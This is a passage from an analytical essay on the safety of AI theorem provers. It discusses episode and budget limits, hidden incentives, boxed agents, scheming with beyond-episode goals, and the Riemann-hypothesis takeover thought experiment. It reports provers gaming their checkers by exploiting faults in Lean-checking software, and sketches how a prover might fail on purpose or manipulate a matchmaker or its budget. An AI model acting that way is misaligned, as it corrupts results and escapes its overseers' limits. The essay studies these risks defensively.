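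The fault was in the software around the kernel, not in the kernel's logic. A training program gets its reward from software that runs Lean and interprets the result, so that software has to work as well as the kernel. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) describes a similar gap in its own checks. The checks confirmed that the Lean code was acceptable and that the theorem's statement was unchanged, but they let the prover alter the material around the theorem. The prover learned to exploit this during reinforcement learning.

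Such cases may show only that training rewarded acceptance and the provers found an easier way to get it. This explanation is simpler than supposing that training gave them an aim of their own, and the LongCat developers' results fit it. They added a stricter check, restarted training from the 80th step, and found much less cheating. But the cheating may not have been well established by that step, so the result doesn't show that a better reward would remove cheating that was.

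*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* concludes that provers trained by reinforcement learning will exploit any loophole that raises their reward. A few cases can't establish this, since a prover first has to come across the loophole. AlphaProof had less opportunity to exploit loopholes than provers that write whole files, because it could only propose tactics, not rewrite the material around a theorem. It still relied on Lean to report the result of each tactic correctly, and it is not established whether it ever benefited from a fault.

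Training on variants could make a fault more dangerous. A prover that only searches would have to come across the fault while working on the target, but one that also trains on variants has perhaps millions of other chances to find it. Each false success then becomes a training example that makes the same trick more likely on the target. A trick that works in one tactic would also earn the highest possible return.

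A user can protect the final answer by running the finished proof through the kernel again, in a patched version of Lean or an independent checker, but this doesn't recover the compute used to learn the trick. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* therefore recommends using the strictest available checks in the reward during training, not only on the finished proofs.

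## What the episode and budget limits constrain

Marvin Minsky usually gets credit for the thought experiment about a theorem prover that takes over the Earth's resources, but he may not have invented it. LessWrong's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, an encyclopedia entry on a forum about AI risk, lists Minsky only as a possible source, with slightly different wording. The philosopher Nick Bostrom retold the story in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In his version, as summarized in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), the AI turns the solar system into "computronium" to maximize its computing power.

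The machine in the story has nothing against people. More computing makes a proof more likely, and its goal puts no value on anything that it would have to destroy to get more. For the takeover to happen, though, four conditions have to hold:

| Condition | In the thought experiment | In AlphaProof |
|---|---|---|
| A model of the outside world | The machine can predict what would happen if it built more computers | The network estimates which tactics will work and how far a proof state is from a proof |
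| Actions that reach the world | It can build things, buy them or persuade people | It can propose tactics, which Lean runs |
| A reward that depends on the result | A plan that takes years still pays if it ends in a proof | The return covers one attempt at one statement |
| No binding cap on resources | It can use whatever it can take | The matchmaker limits each search, and people limit the total TPU time |

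AlphaProof doesn't clearly meet any of the conditions, but the evidence is better for some than for others. The condition about a world model is the hardest to rule out. The network's pre-training text reportedly included code, so its weights may hold some facts about processors and files. But its input during a search is a proof state, and its input during pre-training was limited to 1,024 tokens at a time, according to Hubert and colleagues. No published description mentions any input about the chips it runs on, the people in charge or the time remaining. A planner would need such information to work out how to get more computing power.

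### Four limits with different effects

AlphaProof's episode and budget limits affect its incentives differently. Here an incentive means any behavior that would increase the reward, whether or not the system ever finds it.

| Limit | Who sets it | Can the prover affect it? | What it does to incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations per attempt | Engineers choose the schedule and the matchmaker applies it | Yes, because each failure raises the next allowance | Removes none, since more search would still help |
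| End of the episode | The outer loop | Only by finishing early | Removes the reward for anything that pays off in a later attempt |
| Total TPU time | The people running the system | Perhaps indirectly, if they extend a promising run | Removes none |
| Tactics only | Engineers | No, unless a tactic can run other programs | Leaves incentives alone but removes most ways of acting on them |

A cap on computing can give a prover an incentive to raise the cap. Suppose a prover has a 10% chance of proving the target with 16,000 simulations and a 20% chance with 32,000. If it could double its own cap, it would raise its chance of success by ten percentage points. A prover with unlimited search would gain nothing from being able to do this. The reported penalty of one point per tactic doesn't remove the incentive, because it depends on the length of the proof and not on the amount of search used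 to find it.

The cap on search is a reliable safeguard only if the prover can't change it. AlphaProof's prover can change its search allowance only by failing, since each failure at test time doubles it. A failed attempt gets no reward, so failing on purpose could help only if rewards from later attempts also counted. Those rewards don't count because the episode ends with each attempt, so the doubling gives the prover no incentive to fail.

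The limit on total time has a similar weakness, though here people decide whether to extend it. The DeepMind team gave AlphaProof an extra day on Problem 3 of the 2024 olympiad because it appeared to be making progress. There is no reason to think the network had learned to appear that way, since no reward depended on the team's decision. But a system that earned rewards over the whole run, and could observe when people extended it, could get more computing by looking promising.

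The budget limits on simulations and TPU time restrict how much AlphaProof can do toward a proof, while the episode boundary affects what training rewards. A safety argument that relies on the budget alone needs evidence that the system can't raise the budget, and one that relies on the episode needs evidence that rewards from later episodes don't affect what the network learns in earlier ones.

### How one attempt affects the next

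That is harder to show for test-time RL than for a prover with fixed weights, because test-time RL links episodes on purpose. If θₖ stands for the weights during attempt k, then

θₖ₊₁ = update(θₖ, proofs found up to attempt k).

A proof found in one episode changes the prover's weights at the next update, and so changes its chance of proving the target in later episodes. Whether the prover has an incentive to bring about this effect depends on which rewards training credits to each tactic. If training credits the tactics in an episode only with that episode's return, it does not reward their effect on later episodes.

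Suppose that the prover can prove a variant of the gcd problem either with 5 tactics that check a few cases or with 12 that use the number ab + 1. The longer proof would teach the network the idea needed to prove the target. But the reward subtracts one point per tactic, so the longer proof scores −12 and the shorter one −5, and training favors the shorter one. A prover that aimed to prove the target later would choose the longer proof despite its lower score. AlphaProof's reward discourages that choice, which makes the prover more predictable but less likely to prove the target.

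The matchmaker creates a stranger incentive. Suppose that it gave variants the same weights as in main training, which were apparently 1.0 for statements that the prover settles only some of the time, 0.1 for undecided ones and 0.001 for fully proved ones. With 100 easy variants and 900 that the prover can never settle, the results would be:

| Behavior on the easy variants | Weight of all easy variants | Weight of all hard variants | Share of attempts on easy variants | Overall success rate |
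|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always proves them | 0.1 | 90 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Fails one time in ten | 100 | 90 | 52.6% | 47.4% |

By failing occasionally, the prover keeps being given the easy variants and raises its overall success rate from 0.1% to 47.4%, without proving anything more that the user cares about. No one has reported that AlphaProof did this, and failing never helps within a single attempt. But any learner credited for its long-run success rate has an incentive to do it.

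### Learners that gave up reward now for reward later

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies this kind of incentive experimentally. The matchmaker example is a case of auto-induced distributional shift, in which a learner's behavior changes the data it later receives. The paper calls an incentive *present* if the behavior would improve performance. A present incentive is *revealed* if the learner would learn the behavior given enough capacity and training, and *hidden* otherwise. The learner *pursues* the incentive if it actually behaves that way. An incentive can be present for years without any effect until a change to the training method reveals it.

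The two tests are so simple that a learner should pursue any incentive revealed to it. One is a prediction task with two random targets, both zero on average, so the best prediction is always zero. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one target, the other becomes perfectly predictable at the next step. Predicting just over 0.5 instead of 0 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now, and removes the other target's variance from the expected squared error at the next step. If that variance is greater than 0.25, a learner that counts future errors should make the worse prediction.

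The other test is a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round, whatever happened before. Over many rounds, an agent that always defects averages −1/2 and one that always cooperates averages 0. The researchers trained agents to care only about the current round, so an agent passes the test if it defects.

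Ordinary learning algorithms passed both tests almost every time, but they often failed when population-based training was added with large populations. This method trains many copies of a learner in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. The reward was the same as before, and each copy still learned only from the current step. But copies that happened to cooperate raised their own later scores, so population-based training kept them and discarded the others.

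Selection over a longer period only partly explains the effect, because the effect appeared even when the outer loop acted after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection also picked up a correlation. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated last time, so it tends to have a higher score now. To separate the two mechanisms, they ran a different outer loop that adjusted the weights to increase the total reward over several steps. This loop produced cooperation only when it covered more than one step, as one would expect if the longer period was the cause.

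Another experiment used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, without any outer loop. The correlation alone was sometimes enough to produce cooperation. The agent usually repeats its last move, so it mostly experiences cooperating in rounds after it cooperated, where the reward is 0, and defecting in rounds after it defected, where the reward is −1/2. Its estimated value for cooperating can then be about as high as its estimate for defecting. In three of the five runs shown, the agent cooperated 80–90% of the time even though its method gave no weight to future rewards.

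Context swapping, the proposed remedy, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner benefits from its sacrifice. This reduced the behavior to nearly the level of ordinary learners in both tests, although small populations with very frequent selection still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping worked poorly in a simulated news recommender, where showing an article could change what users liked and who kept using the service. There, population-based training improved accuracy but also changed users' interests more. When recommenders of equal accuracy were compared, the extra change appeared only in those more than 60% accurate, which suggests that weaker learners couldn't find the incentive.

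### Whether AlphaProof's outer loop selects on later results

AlphaProof's outer loop somewhat resembles these experiments, since it links episodes and its matchmaker probably changes the data in response to the prover's results. But in most of the experiments, an outer loop revealed the incentive by keeping or adjusting learners according to their later performance. No published account describes AlphaProof as training competing copies of the network on one target and keeping those that did best later. The network trains on accepted proofs, whichever attempt they come from.

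This way of learning also works against deliberate failure. A failed attempt on an easy variant gives the network no accepted proof to imitate, whereas the network learns the tactics from a successful attempt and becomes less likely to fail next time. If occasional failures keep an easy variant in circulation, the prover practices it more until it stops failing. A preference for failing would therefore tend to disappear unless something outside this process rewarded it.

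The Q-learning result deserves more caution because it didn't need an outer loop. That agent received no observation, so it couldn't distinguish a round after cooperation from a round after defection. AlphaProof's network, by contrast, receives the proof state it evaluates. If earlier behavior leads the matchmaker to offer an easier statement, the network can detect that from the proof state, so it is less likely to attribute the better result to its earlier behavior. The number of simulations, however, depends on earlier failures and probably doesn't appear in the proof state. It is not established whether this affects AlphaProof's estimates.

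Engineers form another outer loop when they choose the search allowances, the share of supervised data and many other settings, presumably by comparing how well different versions did. This selects on later results, but only over a limited number of settings. Krueger and colleagues point out that population-based training has more influence than most methods of this kind because it copies the weights themselves. A choice between two learning rates is unlikely to give the network a detailed strategy for managing its own training.

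A small redesign could change this. Suppose DeepMind trained 50 specialized networks on one target and, every few hours, replaced those that had made the least progress on it. This would serve the user's goal by tying training more closely to the target than rewards for variants do. It would also favor any network whose behavior on variants led to better results later, whether by choosing instructive proofs or by manipulating the matchmaker, and so would reveal incentives that the episode boundary had kept hidden. Context swapping would be a poor remedy because moving networks between targets would undo the specialization that test-time RL is meant to produce.

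### An agent sealed in a room

The experiments show how an episode boundary can fail. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) asked when a boundary would be enough to constrain even an agent far more capable than AlphaProof. Their hypothetical agent, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text to a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining steps earn zero reward.

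The argument that such an agent would not seek outside power is short:

1. The agent chooses actions only to maximize its reward in the current episode.
2. It can affect the outside world only through the operator, who can't leave until the episode is over.
3. By then, all the rewards for that episode are fixed.
4. Outside power therefore can't increase the reward that the agent is trying to maximize.

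*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), a follow-up on the same agent, repeats this argument and adds that the agent might still seek power inside the box. For example, the agent has an incentive to win over the operator, because the operator gives the rewards.

The argument has a gap, because the agent's behavior depends on what it believes about its reward. The computer stores the reward in its memory. An agent might come to believe that the stored number is its real reward, and that it could get someone to alter that number after the episode. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both beliefs fit everything the agent has seen. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a reassuring causal diagram does not guarantee that an agent will behave well.

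The proposed solution is to make the agent prefer world models that use little memory during an episode. Each model starts with a weight proportional to βˡ, where ℓ is the number of memory cells it can use during an episode and β is between 0 and 1. If β is 1/2, a model that needs ten more cells starts with about a thousandth of the weight. A model in which the outside world changes during the episode must track those changes, so it should need more memory than one that treats the outside world as frozen until the door opens.

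They call a model benign if the rewards in it do not depend on outside events that the agent's actions in that episode caused. Their main safety theorem is

lim (β → 0) P(from some episode on, every model the agent uses is benign) = 1.

In words, a severe enough penalty on memory makes it as likely as one wishes that the agent will eventually stop using models in which outside power pays. The theorem depends on two main assumptions:

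- *Prior support.* The true description of the world is among the models that the agent considers. This requires such a huge collection of models that nobody could run the agent.
- *Space requirements.* Any sufficiently accurate model that is not benign uses more memory than a perfectly accurate one.

The proof depends mostly on the assumption about memory, which is supported by an intuition and some evidence that successful learning programs use more memory in larger environments. The proof also assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer. It guarantees only that the agent is eventually safe, not that it is safe after a given number of episodes, so an agent could act on a dangerous model early on. Another theorem is that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor, so the design does not achieve safety by making the agent useless.

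The theorem doesn't apply to AlphaProof, which doesn't weigh models of the world or plan with them. The four-step argument applies better. AlphaProof's return covers one attempt, and a better computer next week can't change whether Lean accepted a proof today. However, the checker remains inside the box. If a tactic can exploit a fault in Lean, it can increase the return before the episode ends, so the episode boundary doesn't protect against this.

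BoMAI, like AlphaProof, learns from one episode to the next. Its safety depends on the agent choosing its actions for the current episode's reward, not on keeping episodes separate, since the operator can go out into the world and come back changed. BoMAI is defined to choose actions this way, whereas AlphaProof's training at most encourages it.

### Goals that outlast the episode

How well the episode boundary constrains a network therefore depends on what the network learns when training rewards it only within episodes. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on AI systems that might behave well in training to gain power later, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes within-episode goals, which concern only what happens before the episode ends, from beyond-episode goals, which also concern what happens afterward. A network with a beyond-episode goal might do well in training because of the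 effects that would have later.

Carlsmith also distinguishes the episode people naturally have in mind from the period over which training rewards results. Finding the length of the rewarded period requires examining the training process. For AlphaProof, the natural episode could be the whole run on one target, but according to the published descriptions, the rewarded period is a single attempt. In the population experiments, the natural episode was one round, and the outer loop extended the rewarded period without anyone changing the reward.

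Even with the right episode boundary, rewards do not fully determine goals. One network might try only to prove the current statement, while another tries to preserve its skill at number theory. The second might also prove every statement as quickly as it could, since training would otherwise change its weights. If both networks propose the same tactics, they earn the same returns, and training does not favor either one. The boundary removes the reward for goals that extend beyond the episode, but it does not penalize them. Krueger and colleagues similarly note that removing an incentive for a behavior does not prohibit the behavior.

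This objection is much stronger for a general-purpose model than for AlphaProof, because representing its own training would do little to help AlphaProof's network with its task. The network is therefore unlikely to have a goal that extends beyond the episode, though only examining the weights could come close to ruling one out.

The narrow set of actions is a separate limit, because it does not depend on what the network has learned. Even if AlphaProof's network somehow had a goal in the outside world, it couldn't order chips or write to an engineer. It could only choose among tactics, and Lean would reject most text that was not meant as a proof step. Hubert and colleagues report that the network's output was limited to 64 tokens when it learned to imitate Mathlib, so it had little practice in producing anything long.

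The strength of this reply depends on what a tactic can do. Lean's `run_tac` tactic runs a program in the middle of a proof, and in principle that program can read and write files. It is not established whether DeepMind blocked tactics like this one, or how it isolated the computers that ran Lean. Either precaution would be easy to take. But the prover's actions are narrow because engineers made them so, and limiting a prover to tactics does not by itself ensure this.

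Tactics can also reach the checker. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls a short burst of newly discovered bugs in Lean's kernel and other proof checkers in 2026, because AI models had become very good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI agent might look for such a bug instead of writing a proof. Breitner, who works on Lean, had not seen any agent try this unless someone had asked it to. The false successes of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 are compatible with that observation, since the model may have found the fault by accident. Breitner responded to the worry by building a checker that comes with a proof of its own correctness.

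### How AI proved the Riemann hypothesis

The thought experiment's example became real on November 20, 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the points where the Riemann zeta function equals zero. These points determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread.

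Alpöge published the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean code, without an ordinary paper. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. The formal statement was in Mathlib before the proof existed, and experts had already vetted it. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code matched it exactly, and several checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof.

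Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a separate check at the University of Waterloo in which all 175,187 files compiled and the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. An independently written kernel checked the 1,484,729 declarations behind the theorems and found no errors. The code also proves a more general version of the hypothesis, covering a family of functions similar to the zeta function.

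Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites a Quanta Magazine report that Alpöge had worked with Claude on the Riemann Hypothesis for months, repeatedly guiding it with his own expertise. In the account quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge was trying to combine two ideas that had worked in a simplified setting, and he steered the work to the right analogous case. From there, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Claude also suggested how long a chain of certain transformations should be, a choice that Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians. His timeline begins with a result that OpenAI announced on October 6 and ends with the general version on November 16.

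An earlier attempt shows how much Claude could already do with little human direction. In August, Anthropic had Claude work on the hypothesis. Claude failed to prove it but found a related result, which two of the company's mathematicians then examined. Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026) is the annotated record of one part of that work. A copy of Claude worked alone for three hours and 34 minutes on instructions from another copy that was coordinating the project. It used its tools 53 times and never accessed the network. It found that the idea in its instructions did not work, then reached a result by using the same mathematical object in a way the instructions had not suggested.

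The August project is closer to the planner in the thought experiment than AlphaProof is. AlphaProof's engineers decided in advance that the system should practice on variants, whereas in the August project one model chose what another should try and changed the plan when it failed. Claude also meets some conditions that AlphaProof does not. It has extensive knowledge of the outside world, including computers and the companies that run them, and its tools can do more than apply tactics.

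### What the proof implies for the thought experiment

The proof shows that an AI system can settle the Riemann hypothesis without taking over the world's resources. We don't know how much computing Claude used, but one company could provide it. The length of the code is a poor guide to how much the proof needed. Alpöge had said that a written version would exceed 250,000 pages, but he later called that figure a joke (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). The real length was about 60,000 pages, and he guessed that most of it was unnecessary. A shortened proof was available by November 25.

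The story was about how a machine with a single goal and no limits would treat everything else, and the Riemann hypothesis was a convenient example of a goal that sounds harmless. The story was wrong if taken as a prediction that any machine capable of proving the hypothesis would first seize the planet. An agent has the most to gain from more computing power when it can't succeed with what it has. Claude could succeed with what it had, so the proof didn't test what such an agent would do if it were stuck.

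Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known writers on the danger of advanced AI, drew a conclusion about capability instead. In a post that Mowshowitz reproduces, he called the hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". In his view, the methods behind the proof should work for anything that a computer can definitely test, including improving AI. This would be a reason for concern even if Claude didn't seek power while working on the proof and had no aims beyond its instructions. Williams points out that the skills involved may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming, which would make the proof a weaker warning.

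Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, finds the same event reassuring. Claude did superhuman research, apparently without wanting much in the outside world, and people could leave it to work unsupervised for weeks. It did not, for example, break into a university's computers to look for someone else's solution. Snider infers that a capable and trustworthy system might also be able to do AI safety research. One commenter objected that this helps only if a lasting solution to AI safety exists and is about as hard to find as the proof was. Another asked how research differs from acting autonomously in the real world.

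Another weakness of the reassuring reading is that Snider relies partly on the lack of news about a break-in, yet he expected security measures to stop one. If so, outsiders would have had trouble telling good behavior from good security. Telling them apart would require records of what Claude tried to do, but the published record covers only a few hours in August, a small part of the work. It shows no attempt to use the network, but according to Anthropic's accompanying annotations, the export omits the text of the model's thinking.

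We can learn little about AlphaProof from either reading. Claude succeeded as a general-purpose model guided by a mathematician, and it had little in common with AlphaProof beyond Lean's checker. A more direct test of the thought experiment would give a capable agent a theorem slightly beyond its computing budget and a forbidden but workable way to get more computing. This test would hardly work on AlphaProof, because the agent would first need an action for requesting more computing.

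## Later provers with and without per-problem training

Provers built since AlphaProof can do more than apply tactics. Many do not update their weights while working on a problem, but a few still train on each one. One of these, a much smaller system that solves integrals, has some of the comparisons that AlphaProof lacks.

### Practice on easier integrals

Simonds and Yoshiyama (2025), in *LADDER*, trained small language models to find indefinite integrals by practicing on easier ones. For each integral, a model wrote a tree of variants. The prompt suggested three to five changes, such as a smaller exponent or a simpler denominator, and asked for ten variants at a time, sometimes in the style of Euler or Gauss. Each variant then became the starting point for easier ones. One branch of a tree has these integrands:

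(x² + 1)/(x⁴ + 2x² + 1) → x²/(x⁴ + 1) → 1/(x² + 1) → 1/x²

Not every step in this branch makes the problem easier. Since x⁴ + 2x² + 1 = (x² + 1)², the original integrand is 1/(x² + 1), and its integral is arctan x. The variant x²/(x⁴ + 1) is much harder, and its integral combines logarithms and arctangents. The next variant is the original problem in simpler form. In one set of experiments, a symbolic algebra program failed to solve about 8% of the variants within five seconds.

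A numerical checker verifies answers, as Lean verifies proofs in AlphaProof. It compares an answer with the integral near five random points and accepts a relative error of up to 1%, so the right answer multiplied by 1.005 would pass. Early on, models earned rewards by returning the integral sign itself as the answer, so Simonds and Yoshiyama added filters to prevent this. They checked the final contest scores against the official solutions.

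The contest, the 2025 qualifying test for the MIT Integration Bee, had 20 questions. A model with 7 billion parameters scored 50% at first and 73% after general training on 9,000 variants of past questions. For each question it still got wrong, it trained for 100 steps on about 800 variants of that question. This raised the score to 90%, which is three or four more correct answers. The method restores the weights before the next question, so training on one question doesn't affect the model's work on another.

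Four experiments bear on what the variants contributed:

| Experiment | Result |
|---|---|
| Train a 3-billion-parameter model on ten integrals without variants | Never above 3% on the test set, then 0% within 30 steps |
| Train the same model on about 500 variants of each of the ten | From 1% to 82% |
| Give the 7-billion-parameter model 100 attempts at each question instead of training on variants | Fewer questions solved than with training |
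| Train on a question's variants without the general training first | None of the extra questions solved |

The contrast between 3% and 82% is the best evidence here that variants can matter. The ten integrals were too hard for the model to earn rewards from, and the variants gave it problems it could solve. AlphaProof had the same difficulty with its targets. But the model here received general training and was tested on other integrals, so the result doesn't show what variants add when a prover trains for one problem.

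The comparison with 100 attempts concerns single problems, but the two methods did not use equal compute. With a batch of 128 per training step, a full run of 100 steps produced at least 12,800 answers to variants. Per-problem practice failed without general training, which suggests that it builds on skills the model already has. This fits AlphaProof's high solve rates from search alone.

Kimina-Prover, another Lean prover that uses test-time RL, is a language model with 72 billion parameters. It reasons toward a complete proof without searching a tree of tactics as AlphaProof does. Numina & Kimi Team's *Kimina-Prover Preview* reports that an early version was the first prover to pass 80% on miniF2F, where the previous best was 72.9%. Wang, Unsal and colleagues (2025) then applied what they call test-time reinforcement learning search in *Kimina-Prover*. Their abstract reports state-of-the-art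 results but doesn't give the gain due to the test-time stage alone or describe what the model trains on during that stage, so it adds little evidence that training on variants helps.

Simonds and Yoshiyama, like the AlphaProof team, abbreviate test-time reinforcement learning to TTRL. Another 2025 method has the same name but works without a proof checker. It samples many answers to a question and rewards those that match the most common one. If six answers out of ten are 12 and four are 15, training pushes the model toward 12, even if the right answer is 15. This can make a model more consistent without making it more accurate, whereas Lean rejects an invalid proof however often a model writes it.

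### AlphaProof Nexus

Unlike AlphaProof, AlphaProof Nexus does no per-problem training. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, describe it as a framework for agents built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google's general-purpose language model. An agent starts from a Lean file that states the target, with `sorry` in place of the proof. Gemini repeatedly edits the file, and Lean reports any errors, until the file compiles without `sorry` or the budget runs out.

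The basic version runs several independent copies of this loop. The full version adds a shared store of unfinished proofs. A cheaper Gemini model ranks them seven at a time by how plausible, clear and novel they are, and these rankings are used to give each proof a chess-style rating. The next episode (one conversation in which Gemini works on a file) usually starts from a highly rated proof, with a bonus for proofs that have had little work so far.

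In the full version, Gemini can also call AlphaProof to fill a gap. AlphaProof then only searches, typically for 400 simulations per goal, which takes less compute than test-time RL. Tsoukalas and colleagues chose this mode because they preferred to use the compute for Gemini. AlphaProof used about 27.5 TPU-hours, or $60, per problem. The largest test-time RL budget on the earlier benchmarks was 12,000 TPU-hours, more than 400 times as much, and would cost about $26,000 at the same hourly price.

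One of the solved problems, number 125 in a catalog of questions from the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators, shows how the work is divided. Let A be the whole numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1, and B those whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. The problem asks whether the share of numbers up to N that are the sum of a member of A and a member of B stays above some fixed positive level once N is large. The question had been open since 1996, and the answer is no.

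In one published run, Gemini wrote an outline with four lemmas. AlphaProof proved three of them in about ten minutes but failed on the fourth, which contained nearly all the difficulty. Gemini described that lemma as "too monolithic" and split it up. One new lemma gives powers of 3 and 4 that nearly coincide, such as 3⁵ = 243 and 4⁴ = 256, and another shows that the sums leave gaps at such points. After a few more edits, AlphaProof took under three minutes to prove everything that remained.

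Each of these lemmas is a step in the final proof, unlike AlphaProof's variants. Here, variants appear only as a suggestion in the basic version's prompt, which advises Gemini to try special cases and generalizations when it gets stuck. Gemini can try these on a single problem without training on millions of variants, but it keeps what it learns only in the file.

The full version solved 9 of the 353 Erdős problems that had Lean statements in an open collection, including two that had been open for 56 years. Inference cost a few hundred dollars per problem, not counting the cost of finding out which problems it could solve. If every attempt cost $300, all 353 would cost about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 per solution. Failed runs could cost more because they continue for up to 3,000 episodes.

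The agent also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. Gemini had picked these as promising and translated them into Lean, so the higher success rate doesn't mean that the agent is better at sequences. To catch bad translations, the agent first had to prove that the formal definition gave the right opening terms of the sequence. The Lean translations of two Erdős problems, including problem 125, initially used the wrong notion of density. The agent proved those versions, then proved the intended statements after they were corrected.

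### How much the simpler agent could do

Tsoukalas and colleagues then ran the basic version on the nine solved Erdős problems, with 100 independent attempts at each. It solved all nine without AlphaProof or the store of earlier attempts. The full version was two to five times cheaper on problems 125 and 138 but cost about twice as much on the others in the main comparison. Giving the basic version access to AlphaProof made it more efficient on two of six problems and made no clear difference on the other four.

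The full version had already solved all nine problems, so the test could not reveal a problem that only the basic version can solve. It still shows that most of what the full version adds was unnecessary for these results. But the basic version did need its larger language model. With either of two smaller Gemini models, it solved none of the nine in 24 hours, and giving one of those models access to AlphaProof didn't help.

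AlphaProof on its own also solved none of the problems, with about 64 TPU-hours of search on each. A few hundred dollars' worth of Gemini use per problem was enough to solve them all. Tsoukalas and colleagues don't report a run of AlphaProof with test-time RL, so it is unknown whether training on variants would have helped it solve any.

Other general-purpose models have done well with proof tools. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) tested models on 423 tasks that required writing a program in Lean and proving that it meets its specification. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 95.0% of them with up to 50 model calls per task. *From Chatbot to Proof Agent* (Stoskopf, 2026), a summer-school lecture, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 proved 10 of the 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam Competition in the proof assistant Rocq. That run took more than two days and about 1.9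 billion tokens, so a prover can need a lot of compute even without per-problem training.

It is less clear how much structure such an agent needs. In Yao's experiments, an agent that divided the work among several copies of the model solved more medium-difficulty tasks with fewer tokens, but a single agent working without interruption did better on the hardest tasks. In the Nexus experiments, by contrast, the elaborate version's advantage was on hard problems. The tasks and designs differ too much to say which pattern is more general.

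### From theorems to the Signal protocol

AlphaProof started with a statement written by people, but by November 2026 Google DeepMind had agents that also helped write the statements. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes their use on the reference implementation of Signal, an encryption protocol that protects messages in apps including Signal and WhatsApp.

An agent working under human guidance wrote specifications, which state in Lean what the code must do. Other agents worked on the proofs without supervision, and the system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel checked it against the approved specification. The proofs cover the machine code the processor runs, so they would expose an error introduced by the compiler. Among other things, they establish forward secrecy, which means someone who steals today's keys can't use them to read earlier messages.

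Chaudhuri and colleagues report that the agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, but the summary of the company's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives the figure as "over three million". The project took four weeks. It found no new vulnerabilities in the parts of the protocol it examined but did identify known flaws in older versions, according to a WIRED report quoted in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026). The work covered a test program for one-to-one messaging, not the whole Signal library, according to *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (EconoTimes, 2026).

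People have to trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and definitions of what each machine instruction does, though they don't have to read the proofs. An olympiad problem takes a few lines to state, and even then a small mistake can change the problem. A mistake in the Signal specification could leave a security flaw that the proofs don't cover.

### Wider actions and different stopping rules

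The systems differ in what they can do as well as in whether they train:

| System | Do the weights change for each problem? | Who or what makes the subproblems? | Actions | What ends a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof with test-time RL | Yes | A language model writes variants | Apply a tactic | A proof, or people stop it |
| LADDER at test time | Yes, and then they go back | The model writes variants before training | Write an answer | 100 training steps |
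| Nexus, basic version | No | Gemini adds lemmas | Edit marked parts of a Lean file | A proof or the end of the budget |
| Nexus, full version | No | Gemini adds lemmas | The same edits, plus calls to AlphaProof | A proof or 3,000 episodes |
| AlphaProof Code | No such training described | Not established | Write specifications and proofs | Not established |

Stoskopf calls the program around the model a "harness". It contains the tools, memory, budgets and stopping conditions. The model chooses what to try, while the harness controls what runs and for how long. AlphaProof's outer loop did the same job, so its limits carry over directly in this respect. In the full version of Nexus, Gemini can make at most 5 calls to AlphaProof and 90 edits per episode, and it has no action that raises these limits.

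As with AlphaProof, a cap doesn't remove the incentive for more computing. Yao found that success rates rose with the number of calls allowed, so these agents would also do better with a larger budget. Part of the argument for AlphaProof's safety is that its network probably had no information about its budget. That part doesn't apply to Gemini, because a general language model has learned what a budget is, and the Nexus prompt mentions the supply of tool calls and instructs Gemini to use them all.

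The system also must not be able to change its harness. *AIProver* (Ganesh, 2026) describes an agent that translates research mathematics into Lean and improves in two ways. Reinforcement learning updates the model, and an evolutionary search rewrites the harness to suit the updated model. Together with other training, this raised the share of correct translations from 15.7% to 36.7%. The search covers the harness's whole control flow. If that includes the stopping rules, the search could select a harness that allows longer runs because it solves more, even if no model planned this. Engineers can prevent this by enforcing the limits from outside the part that evolves.

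### Notes, ratings and the end of an episode

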